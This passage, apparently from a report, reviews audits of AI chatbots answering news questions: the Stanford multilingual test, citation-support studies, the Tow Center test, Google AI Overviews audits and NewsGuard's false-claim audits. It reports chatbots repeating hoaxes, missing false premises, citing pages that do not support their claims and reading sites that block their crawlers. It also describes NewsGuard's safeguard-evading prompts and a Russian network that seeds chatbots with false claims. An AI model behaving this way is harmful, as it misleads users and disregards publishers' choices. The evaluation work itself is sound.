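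A chatbot can make mistakes even when the right article is its only source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports an audit of three browsers that summarise the open news article. An AI judge found that the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in the summaries. The rest contradicted the article or contained something the judge could not verify from it, which may include true background information. Picking one number out of an article is easier than summarising all of it, so this result is compatible with the small share of reading errors in the Stanford table, but it suggests that the share would be higher for longer answers.

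### The gap in Hindi

Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI. The stronger models had smaller gaps. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8 points lower in Hindi than in its best language, and Claude nearly 14 points lower. A program marked all six languages by the same rule, so the gap can't be explained by differences in marking, which are a problem for the EBU's comparison of languages.

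French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within two and a half points of English, so the gap in Hindi does not reflect a general weakness outside English. Suzgun and colleagues also rule out poor command of Hindi, which the models wrote fluently. They blame retrieval, saying that search tools often return English pages for Hindi questions and that the chatbot then repeats details from those pages. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi-language outlet. Search also helped less in Hindi, adding as little as 15 points to GPT-5's accuracy, compared with 31 points in English.

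The evidence that English pages were the main cause is weaker than the evidence for poor retrieval in general. English Wikipedia was the most cited source in Hindi, but it received only 3.1% of citations, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language outlet. It was also among the three most cited sources in Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was normal. Source divergence accounted for about the same share of errors in Hindi (38.5%) as in French (39.5%). If English substitutes were the main reason for the gap, they would probably account for a larger share of the Hindi errors.

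The choice of stories explains some of the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, on which the models did worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrows the gap without closing it. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location. Someone asking in Hindi from Kanpur might get more Hindi pages, and better answers, than the researchers did.

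### What search and citations add

The researchers repeated the US & Canada questions with search turned off. Accuracy fell least for GPT-5, by 31 percentage points, and most for Grok 4, by 46. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions.

The models' score of 51–61% without search is a poor measure of how much they knew. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) contains short-answer questions about news from November and December 2025, with no options to choose from. Without search, the models tested got between 3.5% and 21.5% right. Some of the correct answers were still informed guesses. Asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models correctly inferred the CIA from its history of covert operations. The answer options in the Stanford test explain only part of the difference in scores, because the *LiveNewsBench* questions are also harder,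 each requiring facts from several articles.

Search tools also affect how models rank. With a search tool built by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of their questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 74%. With the companies' own search tools, Claude fell to 40% and GPT-5.2 rose to 90%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-5.4, which scored 70% with OpenAI's search, 49% with no search, and 36% with results from DuckDuckGo, so bad search results can be worse than none. The Stanford scores therefore reflect both the model and its search tool, and GPT-5's fifth place doesn't show that OpenAI's models are generally weak on news.

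In the Stanford test, citing sources often did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 84.7% and came third. The researchers found no significant correlation between how often a model cites sources and how often it is right. The rank correlation was 0.31, but with only six models it would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. Citation and accuracy did go together across languages, with Hindi answers having both the fewest citations and the most errors.

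### Questions with a false premise

People often get details wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such errors, the researchers took US & Canada questions from four of the days and used Gemini 3 Flash to insert one false detail into each. They put 100 of these questions to four models and added a sixth option to the usual five.

On 19 February, for example, the real news was that Jesse Jackson, the civil-rights leader, had died at 84. The altered question replaced him with his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., as the man who had died at that age, and asked for the son's birth name. The options included Jesse Louis Burns, which was the father's birth name, and Jesse Louis Jackson, the name he took after his stepfather adopted him. The last option was "None of the above", which the researchers counted as correct. GPT-5 chose Jesse Louis Jackson and did not mention that the son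 was alive.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Flagged the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Suzgun and colleagues counted a false premise as flagged if the model explicitly pointed out or corrected the falsehood in its reasoning. Grok 4 was the most accurate model, although it flagged far fewer false premises than Gemini 3 Pro, which flagged them most often and came second in accuracy. They infer that detecting a false premise and recovering the right answer are separate skills, and suggest that Grok's searches often turned up the true facts even when it hadn't detected the error.

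The scoring undermines this explanation. In the three altered questions the researchers published, the last option is "None of the above" in one and "Insufficient information to answer" in the other two. That option is the stated answer in the Jackson case and the only one that fits the facts in the other two. The researchers also define accuracy in this test as whether the model abstains, and Stanford HAI calls it "adversarial (or abstention) accuracy". Neither explicitly says that the last option was correct in all 100 questions, but everything published suggests that it was.

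If the last option, abstaining, was always correct, the test does not measure recovery. A model that realised the user meant the elder Jackson and chose Jesse Louis Burns would have recovered the true fact but been marked wrong. A model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The ordinary questions had no such option, so the results do not show how readily each model would abstain when nothing is wrong with the question. Grok's lead may partly reflect a greater readiness to abstain. GPT-5's score of 19% would mean only that it abstained about one time in five, although the researchers call it barely above chance because blind guessing among six options gives 16.7%.

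Claude's results are harder to interpret. It flagged 78 false premises and got 46 questions right, so in at least 32 cases it pointed out the error and still chose a wrong option. Some of these replies may have contradicted themselves. Others may have helpfully corrected the mistake and then answered the question the person meant to ask. The published figures do not show how many replies were of each kind.

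The detection rates vary widely between models and don't depend on which option was correct. GPT-5 did not flag 64% of the false premises, compared with 20% for Gemini 3 Pro. A warning that the question contains an error is probably more useful to a reader than the correct multiple-choice answer. With 100 questions per model, the two-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude is not meaningful, but GPT-5's deficit is far too large to be due to chance.

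No single model in the study fell from 95% accuracy to 19%, though that misleading version of the results spread quickly. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 19%, and Grok 4 from 96% to 70%. The researchers invite the misreading by describing a collapse from 95% to 19%. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, summarised the study as showing that chatbots can be 95% accurate on the daily news, but that accuracy can drop to 19% when a user misremembers a detail. The alterations to the questions, such as moving a statistic from one think tank to another, were also subtler than many ordinary slips. The researchers call the results suggestive and warn against taking them as a measure of everyday use.

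### Limits of the design

Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions, scored highest. A model may do better on questions it wrote, for instance because it words its searches much as it worded the questions. The researchers estimated that any such advantage was at most about one point. Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

Nobody checked all 2,100 questions by hand. The researchers corrected four faulty answer keys and left in some questions that they admit are debatable. One question drew on a BBC report that the teen drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the averages for each season, chose "five million" and was marked wrong. In other questions, "more than 34%" in the article became "34%" in the answer options.

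For *LiveNewsBench*, by comparison, a human reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automated check. The Stanford answer keys can't have been wrong nearly that often, because two models from different companies each agreed with them about 95% of the time. But when a model gets only four or five questions in 100 wrong, one or two faulty questions would account for a large part of its errors. The best models' true error rates on questions of this kind may therefore be slightly lower than the measured ones.

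Most other features of the design made the task easier than everyday use. Each question was precise and stated the date, while real users tend to be vague. Each also asked for a single fact, unlike the EBU's question about Trump's reasons for bombing Yemen. The BBC is prominent and widely indexed, so its stories are probably easier to find than a small local newspaper's, although its restrictions on crawlers put companies that respect them at a disadvantage. The API versions may behave differently from the apps, which add their own hidden instructions.

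The study also had no human baseline. The researchers wanted people to answer the same questions, but found this too difficult to organise while the news was fresh. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary reader with a search engine and a few minutes would score above or below 95%.

### Earlier and later tests

The researchers measure progress against RealTimeQA, which Kasai and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each week it takes questions from quizzes on news websites such as CNN's. The best systems with retrieval scored about 60% at first and just over 80% by 2024. The comparison with 95% is rough, because a quiz about the week's big stories differs from a question about a detail in that morning's article, and each release of RealTimeQA has only about ten questions. Still, a rise of this size on a task that was probably harder suggests real improvement.

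FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues, instead keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers as the world changes. Some answers change quickly, others slowly, and some questions contain false premises. One weakness is that models become able to answer many of the questions without search. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 74% of FreshQA, and for 47% of the 154 questions whose answers change fastest. The answer key also goes out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their own set, a third of which came from FreshQA, and traced 76% of the annotation errors to answers that had changed since they were recorded.

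Writing new questions every day, as the Stanford group did, avoids both problems but makes the test hard to repeat, because the web now includes later articles. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial questions, can be repeated because it stores each question with a short program that looks up the current answer in professional data. Over three days, 70% of the answers changed. Six models with general web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%, and a model could get the same total on consecutive days while answering different questions correctly.

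## Tests of whether citations support the answers

GPT-5 cited a source in nearly every answer in the Stanford test, but a cited page may not contain what the answer claims. Checking this requires comparing the answer with the cited pages sentence by sentence. Researchers did this by hand in 2023 and now mostly use AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Most of the questions in these tests have not been about the news.

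### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later tests still use. Citation recall is the share of checkable statements in an answer that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and count every sentence about the outside world as checkable, even "The Pope is Catholic". A sentence has full support if a grader judges it correct with "according to the cited pages" added at the front.

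Suppose someone asks for the latest on the invented earthquake from the first section, and a chatbot replies with four sentences.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earthquake struck early on Monday. | A | The time of the earthquake | Yes |
| It killed at least 1,150 people and injured 3,000. | B and C | Only the deaths in B, only the injuries in C | Yes |
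| The government has declared three days of mourning. | D | The rescue work, with nothing about mourning | No |
| Schools will stay closed until next week. | None | | No |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations (A, B and C) support their sentence, so precision is 75%. B and C each cover only half of the second sentence, but both count because together they cover all of it. If B had contained both numbers, C would no longer count and precision would drop to 50%, although the reader would be no worse off.

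A chatbot can raise its recall by attaching a dozen pages to every sentence, but this lowers its precision. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is 60% here. These figures don't measure whether the answer is true. The government may well have declared three days of mourning even if the cited pages don't support that claim.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 paid graders marked the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%, almost the same as in the invented example. YouChat lowered the average recall with a score of 11%, while the other three averaged 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, probably because it often copied or closely paraphrased the pages it cited, but the graders found its answers the least helpful. Systems with less precise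 citations tended to give answers that seemed more helpful, though four systems are too few to establish a general rule.

The queries came mostly from old Google searches, a Reddit forum, how-to guides, debate topics and Oxford exam essays, and few concerned current events. The results are now out of date, but the definitions are still in use. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, uses an AI judge to calculate both measures. The grading rules matter a great deal. For example, if only a reference's title is available, the judge counts the reference as support as long as the title looks relevant.

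### The Tow Center test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI tools could identify the news articles that passages came from. It published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose 20 publishers, took ten articles at random from each and copied a passage from every article. They gave the passages to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

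CJR's test asked chatbots to trace a passage to its source, not to answer questions about events, although people often quote its result as the share of news questions that chatbots get wrong. The task was easy for a conventional search engine because the researchers picked passages that Google would find within its first three results. Chatbots rewrite the query before sending it to their search tool, which probably loses some of the exact wording that would identify the article. A chatbot could fail this test and still correctly report who won yesterday's election. CJR acknowledges that the design may not reflect how people normally use these tools.

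Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. A response counted as fully correct only if it gave the right article, publisher and URL, so a bad link was enough to disqualify it. Across Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 citations led to error pages, often even when it had identified the right article. Its 94% error rate therefore reflects the quality of its links more than its ability to recognise a news story. More than half of Gemini's responses also contained invented or broken URLs, but this was much rarer in the other tools.

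The rates also depend on how often each tool declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than their free counterparts, but also more incorrectly, because they declined less often.

Some tools found the right story but linked to a copy of it. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten passages from the *Texas Tribune*, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. The publisher loses visitors and credit as a result. This matters less to a reader checking a fact, because a faithful copy on Yahoo News contains the same sentences. However, the copy may lack later corrections to the original.

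### Crawler blocks and licences

The Tow Center had deliberately included publishers that block AI crawlers, so some of the tools should not have been able to read certain articles. A publisher sets these rules for each crawler in its robots.txt file, and what it loses by blocking one depends on the product. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists a separate OpenAI crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT, and a Google setting, Google-Extended, that controls whether Gemini may train on a site's content and use it in answers. Publishers can refuse both and stay in Google's ordinary search results. Copilot shares a crawler with the Bing search engine, so a publisher that blocks it also disappears from Bing, and none of the Tow Center's 20 publishers had blocked it.

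Few sites across the whole web block the crawlers that serve AI search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 6.0% block Perplexity's crawler and 6.5% block one of OpenAI's, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Some news outlets allow access only to the one AI company they have a licence with.

Robots.txt has no legal force of its own, and blocking a tool doesn't guarantee that it won't find the article. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 passages from publishers that had blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten passages from *National Geographic*, which had blocked its crawlers and put the articles behind a paywall. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text quoted elsewhere. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) compared the robots.txt files of 105 news publishers with 31 million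 AI citations and found that blocks had no effect on citations by Grok, DeepSeek or Google's AI Overviews. The study comes from Goodie, a marketing firm, so it deserves some caution.

Licensing deals usually give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, but they did not ensure correct citations in the Tow Center test. ChatGPT identified one of ten passages from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and gave no URL for it. *Time*, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

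*Revealed* (IPPR, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how blocks and licences shape answers to news questions. For the study, published in January, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google search, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google showed an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, for 61 of the queries.

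| Tool | Share of answers that used the BBC |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 0% |
| Gemini | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the difference between 0% and 52.5% is more likely to come from the different rules for the two products than from an inability to find BBC stories. A publisher can keep its work out of Gemini's answers with little downside. In the spring of 2026, however, it could keep its work out of AI Overviews only with settings that also affected its ordinary search results, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). OpenAI replied that it respects the BBC's choice not to appear in ChatGPT, as quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Perplexity cited the BBC despite a block on its crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top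 newsbrands*. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 cited the BBC most, in 28.5% of its answers.

The *Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, and the *Telegraph* in 4%. But the *Guardian* was also the most common source in Gemini, at 53%, so the OpenAI deal cannot fully explain how often it appears. On average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand. Nielsen (2026) applied a standard index of market concentration to IPPR's data and reached the conclusion in his title, *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*. The percentages for individual outlets are rough because they come from only 100 British queries. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, had already found a similar pattern in more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models.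 Only 9% were to news sources, and a small number of outlets received most of those.

Paywalls, like crawler blocks, often change only which outlet a chatbot cites. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search on. The models conveyed some of an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time when the outlet had a paywall and 70% when it was free, usually because they had found the same story elsewhere.

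Readers often could not tell whose reporting an answer used. Only 52% of the answers linked to any Canadian news site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named the outlet in 74% to 97% of answers. About half of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting also departed from the article in some way. Bridgman and Owen do not count this as an error rate, because an answer based on another newspaper's account would also depart from the article.

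### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people see Google's AI Overviews than choose to ask a chatbot, and the largest test of the overviews is fairly close to a test on news because it used trending searches. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 of these searches into Google from a server in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. About half of the searches were about sport and only 4% were about politics. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of the political searches. The busiest days coincided with the Oscars, the start of a college basketball tournament and the launch of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon.

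An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It classified 89.0% of the claims as supported, 7.0% as absent from every cited page, 2.7% as contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% as claims on which the cited pages disagreed. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The test is more lenient than citation recall because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, regardless of where the citation appears.

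In other respects, the 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not collect posts from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. The same could happen with any live news page. On politics, 93.65% of claims had support, but that figure is based on only 162 overviews.

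Oumi, an AI company, got a much worse result when it tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions written by OpenAI, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the *Times* article, reports that 91% of answers were correct in the second test, up from 85%. But the cited pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% in the first test. In its own account of the February results, Oumi reports that 67% of all claims had support and that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

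Oumi's 67% may be lower than the 89% found by Xu and colleagues largely because Oumi checked less of the cited pages. Google's citations often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked only that passage, while Xu and colleagues read the whole page. A claim supported only elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test but pass theirs. Oumi's questions were also harder, and it used its own commercial fact-checking model as the judge.

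The two sets of results look more alike when whole overviews are counted instead of individual claims. Xu and colleagues found that only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims leaves most overviews with at least one. Readers who plan to rely on the whole summary need the rate per overview, while the rate per claim is the relevant one for someone who wants a single fact.

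Google said that Oumi's study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair if the question is how reliable overviews are on news. SimpleQA is closer to a quiz, with questions such as when Bob Marley's house became a museum. (The overview said 1987. The museum opened in 1986, and one of the three cited pages gave both years.)

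*The New York Times* also cited an estimate by Oumi that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure holds only if every search brings up an overview. If overviews appeared as rarely as Xu and colleagues found, the same calculation would give about seven million an hour.

The newspaper found one clear failure on news. In late 2025 a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the AI Overview was that there were "no credible reports" of his death, although a *Daily Mail* headline about it appeared directly below. The most recent audit of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), covers only medical questions.

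### Chatbots and research agents

Invented links have become rare in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and put 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models. Only 1–2% of the cited addresses were invented, probably mainly because these chatbots now take at least 95% of their citations from their search results. Grok 3 did much worse in the Tow Center's test, with 154 links to error pages, but that task was harder because it required the address of one particular article.

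Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim in a chatbot's answer supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the chatbot and the setting. Other claims were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer. For 14–53% of claims, the support was in a page that the chatbot had found but not cited, so readers could not see it. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had found, and these were rated the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation. A missing citation is therefore a modest sign that a claim may be wrong, though many uncited claims are true.

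Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports with many citations, have the same weakness. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them.

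Models' citations were less reliable when the models were allowed to search more. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of its citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model working from hundreds of passages can more easily attach a fact to the wrong one.

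Their method may exaggerate the problem. The program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. It also checks each page separately, so if two pages support a sentence only when taken together, both can fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would count both. Neither rule explains why GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 differed so much when both were tested the same way, or why the links kept working while support for the claims fell.

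*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents that included debate questions, found that 40–80% of citations were accurate. In Perplexity's research mode, the listed sources did not support 97.5% of statements.

None of these tests of chatbots and research agents is specifically about news. The EBU's review is still the broadest evidence on whether citations support chatbots' answers to news questions. It found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers, but that figure includes answers with no direct link, so it can't be converted into citation recall or precision.

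## NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news sites, has regularly asked the leading chatbots about false claims spreading online since July 2024. These audits can catch a chatbot that repeats a hoax and links to the website that invented it. Such an answer would pass a citation test because the page does support the claim. The chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024, 40% in December 2024, 35% in August 2025 and just over 28% in January 2026. Every prompt concerns a known falsehood, and a third of the prompts come from an analyst posing as someone who wants to spread it, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong.

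### How an audit works

NewsGuard's analysts keep a catalogue of claims they have shown to be false, which NewsGuard puts at 64,000 examples. For each audit they choose ten that are in circulation, on politics, health, international affairs or companies and brands. They put each claim to every chatbot in three ways, which NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* defines as follows:

- the "innocent user" asks a neutral question about the claim;
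- the "leading prompt" assumes the claim is true and asks for more details;
- the "malign actor" tries to make the chatbot write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, so NewsGuard collects 300 answers when it tests ten chatbots and 330 when it tests eleven. In August 2025, for example, a neutral prompt asked whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", which he had not. A leading prompt on the same claim might ask why he said it, and a malign one might request a news script about the public's anger.

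Analysts then give each answer one of three verdicts. A "debunk" refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A "non-response" does neither, for instance because the chatbot says it lacks the context to judge. "Misinformation" repeats the claim, either as fact or with only a warning to be cautious.

NewsGuard often counts both false answers and non-responses in a chatbot's "fail rate", which can change how a chatbot compares with others. Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* reports that the Chinese chatbot repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave vague or unhelpful answers 53% of the time, for a fail rate of 83%. It ranked tenth out of eleven chatbots, although its 30% share of false answers was lower than the average in NewsGuard's December 2024 audit.

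### Whether the error rate doubled

In September 2025, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported the audits' best-known result, that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Both numbers are correct, but each comes from a single month. The table shows them among nine other audits. Its last column gives false answers as a share of the prompts that chatbots did not decline.

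| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | False, when the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
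| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

August 2024 tied with September for the lowest rate of false answers in the table. A comparison that starts and ends one month earlier shows a fall from 30% to 20%. The six audits from 2024 average 26%, and the five from 2025 average 29%. January 2026 is close to both, at just over 28%. The rate varies a lot from month to month but shows no clear trend.

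The swings probably have more to do with the claims than with the chatbots, because NewsGuard picks new claims each time. It suggested that September 2024 was easier because several of that month's hoaxes concerned prominent subjects and fact-checkers had widely debunked them. It blamed the weak results of June 2025 on a rush of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran, and said the better results in July might reflect a quieter month. Some audits also use a different design. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covered seven languages and reported fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Those rates are less alarming given that the fail rate in the ordinary audit a month earlier was 62%.

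The September 2025 press release adds to the confusion. Its subtitle reads "average fail rate doubles", but according to the text, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35% when non-responses are counted as failures. NewsGuard also emphasized in the release that it was publishing each chatbot's score for the first time.

The Decoder, a German technology site, published most of those scores. Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT and Meta AI in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot was given only 30 prompts, so Claude's score represents three answers and Pi's 17, and only the large gaps mean much. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% over the year, which is an increase from two false answers to five. Perplexity's change is harder to attribute to chance, because it debunked every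 claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 14 of 30 answers a year later.

NewsGuard now publishes the audits quarterly. The January 2026 edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* covered eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2. NewsGuard tested the same eleven in May and published that audit on 8 June, but left the overall rate out of the public summary. The latest public overall rate therefore appears to be January's 28%.

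### Declining less and answering more

The clearest trend in the table is the fall in declined prompts, from 31% in August 2024 to none a year later. Axios attributes this to two changes by developers. In 2024 they had trained most chatbots to decline many questions about news and politics and not to respond when they lacked an answer. Over the following year they relaxed this caution and connected the chatbots to the web.

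From August 2024 to August 2025, the share of false answers rose by 17 percentage points and the share of debunks by 14. When chatbots answered, they were wrong 26% of the time in the first audit and 35% in the second. But across all the audits in the table, this error rate fell slightly, from an average of 34% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. Chatbots repeated as many hoaxes as before mainly because they answered more often. They may have improved more than the averages suggest if the questions they used to decline were the hardest.

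For someone who sincerely wants to know, a wrong answer is probably worse than no answer, because it gives them less reason to look elsewhere. NewsGuard sees drawbacks to both and says that the old refusals "left users in the dark". But its fail rate includes refusals even when the user asks for propaganda, where declining is a perfectly good response.

NewsGuard has not always treated refusals this way. Axios reported that an earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian narratives put them in the same category as debunks, "No Misinformation". NewsGuard's analysts also approved of a voice assistant that declined in Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026, *Risky AI*). They asked three voice assistants to produce false claims as realistic, radio-style audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

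Search can make a chatbot more likely to repeat a new hoax because posts and articles spreading the hoax usually appear within hours, while a fact-check may take days. A chatbot without search has no information about the claim and may say so, but one with search finds several pages that all support it. NewsGuard suspects that chatbots treat the number of times a claim appears as a sign that it is true.

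Chatbots can also pick up false claims from mainstream news outlets. In June 2025, social media users posted a flight-tracking screenshot as evidence that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, checked the flight numbers and found that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace. The airline, Cargolux, and the tracking site, Flightradar24, both said the same. But the *Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had already run the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of eleven chatbots repeated it as fact. A reader who trusted the *Telegraph* would have done much the same, and the chatbots could not call the airline to check.

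Search made chatbots far more accurate in the Stanford test, where a published BBC story contained the answer to every question. But no such story exists for a hoax until someone writes a correction. In a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*. Corrections don't always work, though. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles on them.

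The audits can't show how much of the change is due to search, because developers added search while they were also releasing new models and making chatbots refuse less often.

### Websites written for chatbots

Some publishers of false claims want chatbots to pick up those claims. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, count 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and argue that it targets search engines and crawlers more than human readers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* puts the number of false claims behind those articles at 207.

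One example is the invented "flock of sheep" quotation, which came from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, and spread through the Pravda network. Grosu never said it, so no reliable outlet had reported it, and few had any reason to publish a denial. A search for his name and the phrase would therefore bring up mostly pages that repeated the quotation. When NewsGuard asked its neutral question in August 2025, six of ten chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, presented the quotation as real. Perplexity cited social media posts as its evidence.

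Blocking the network's websites is only partly effective. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped citing them directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

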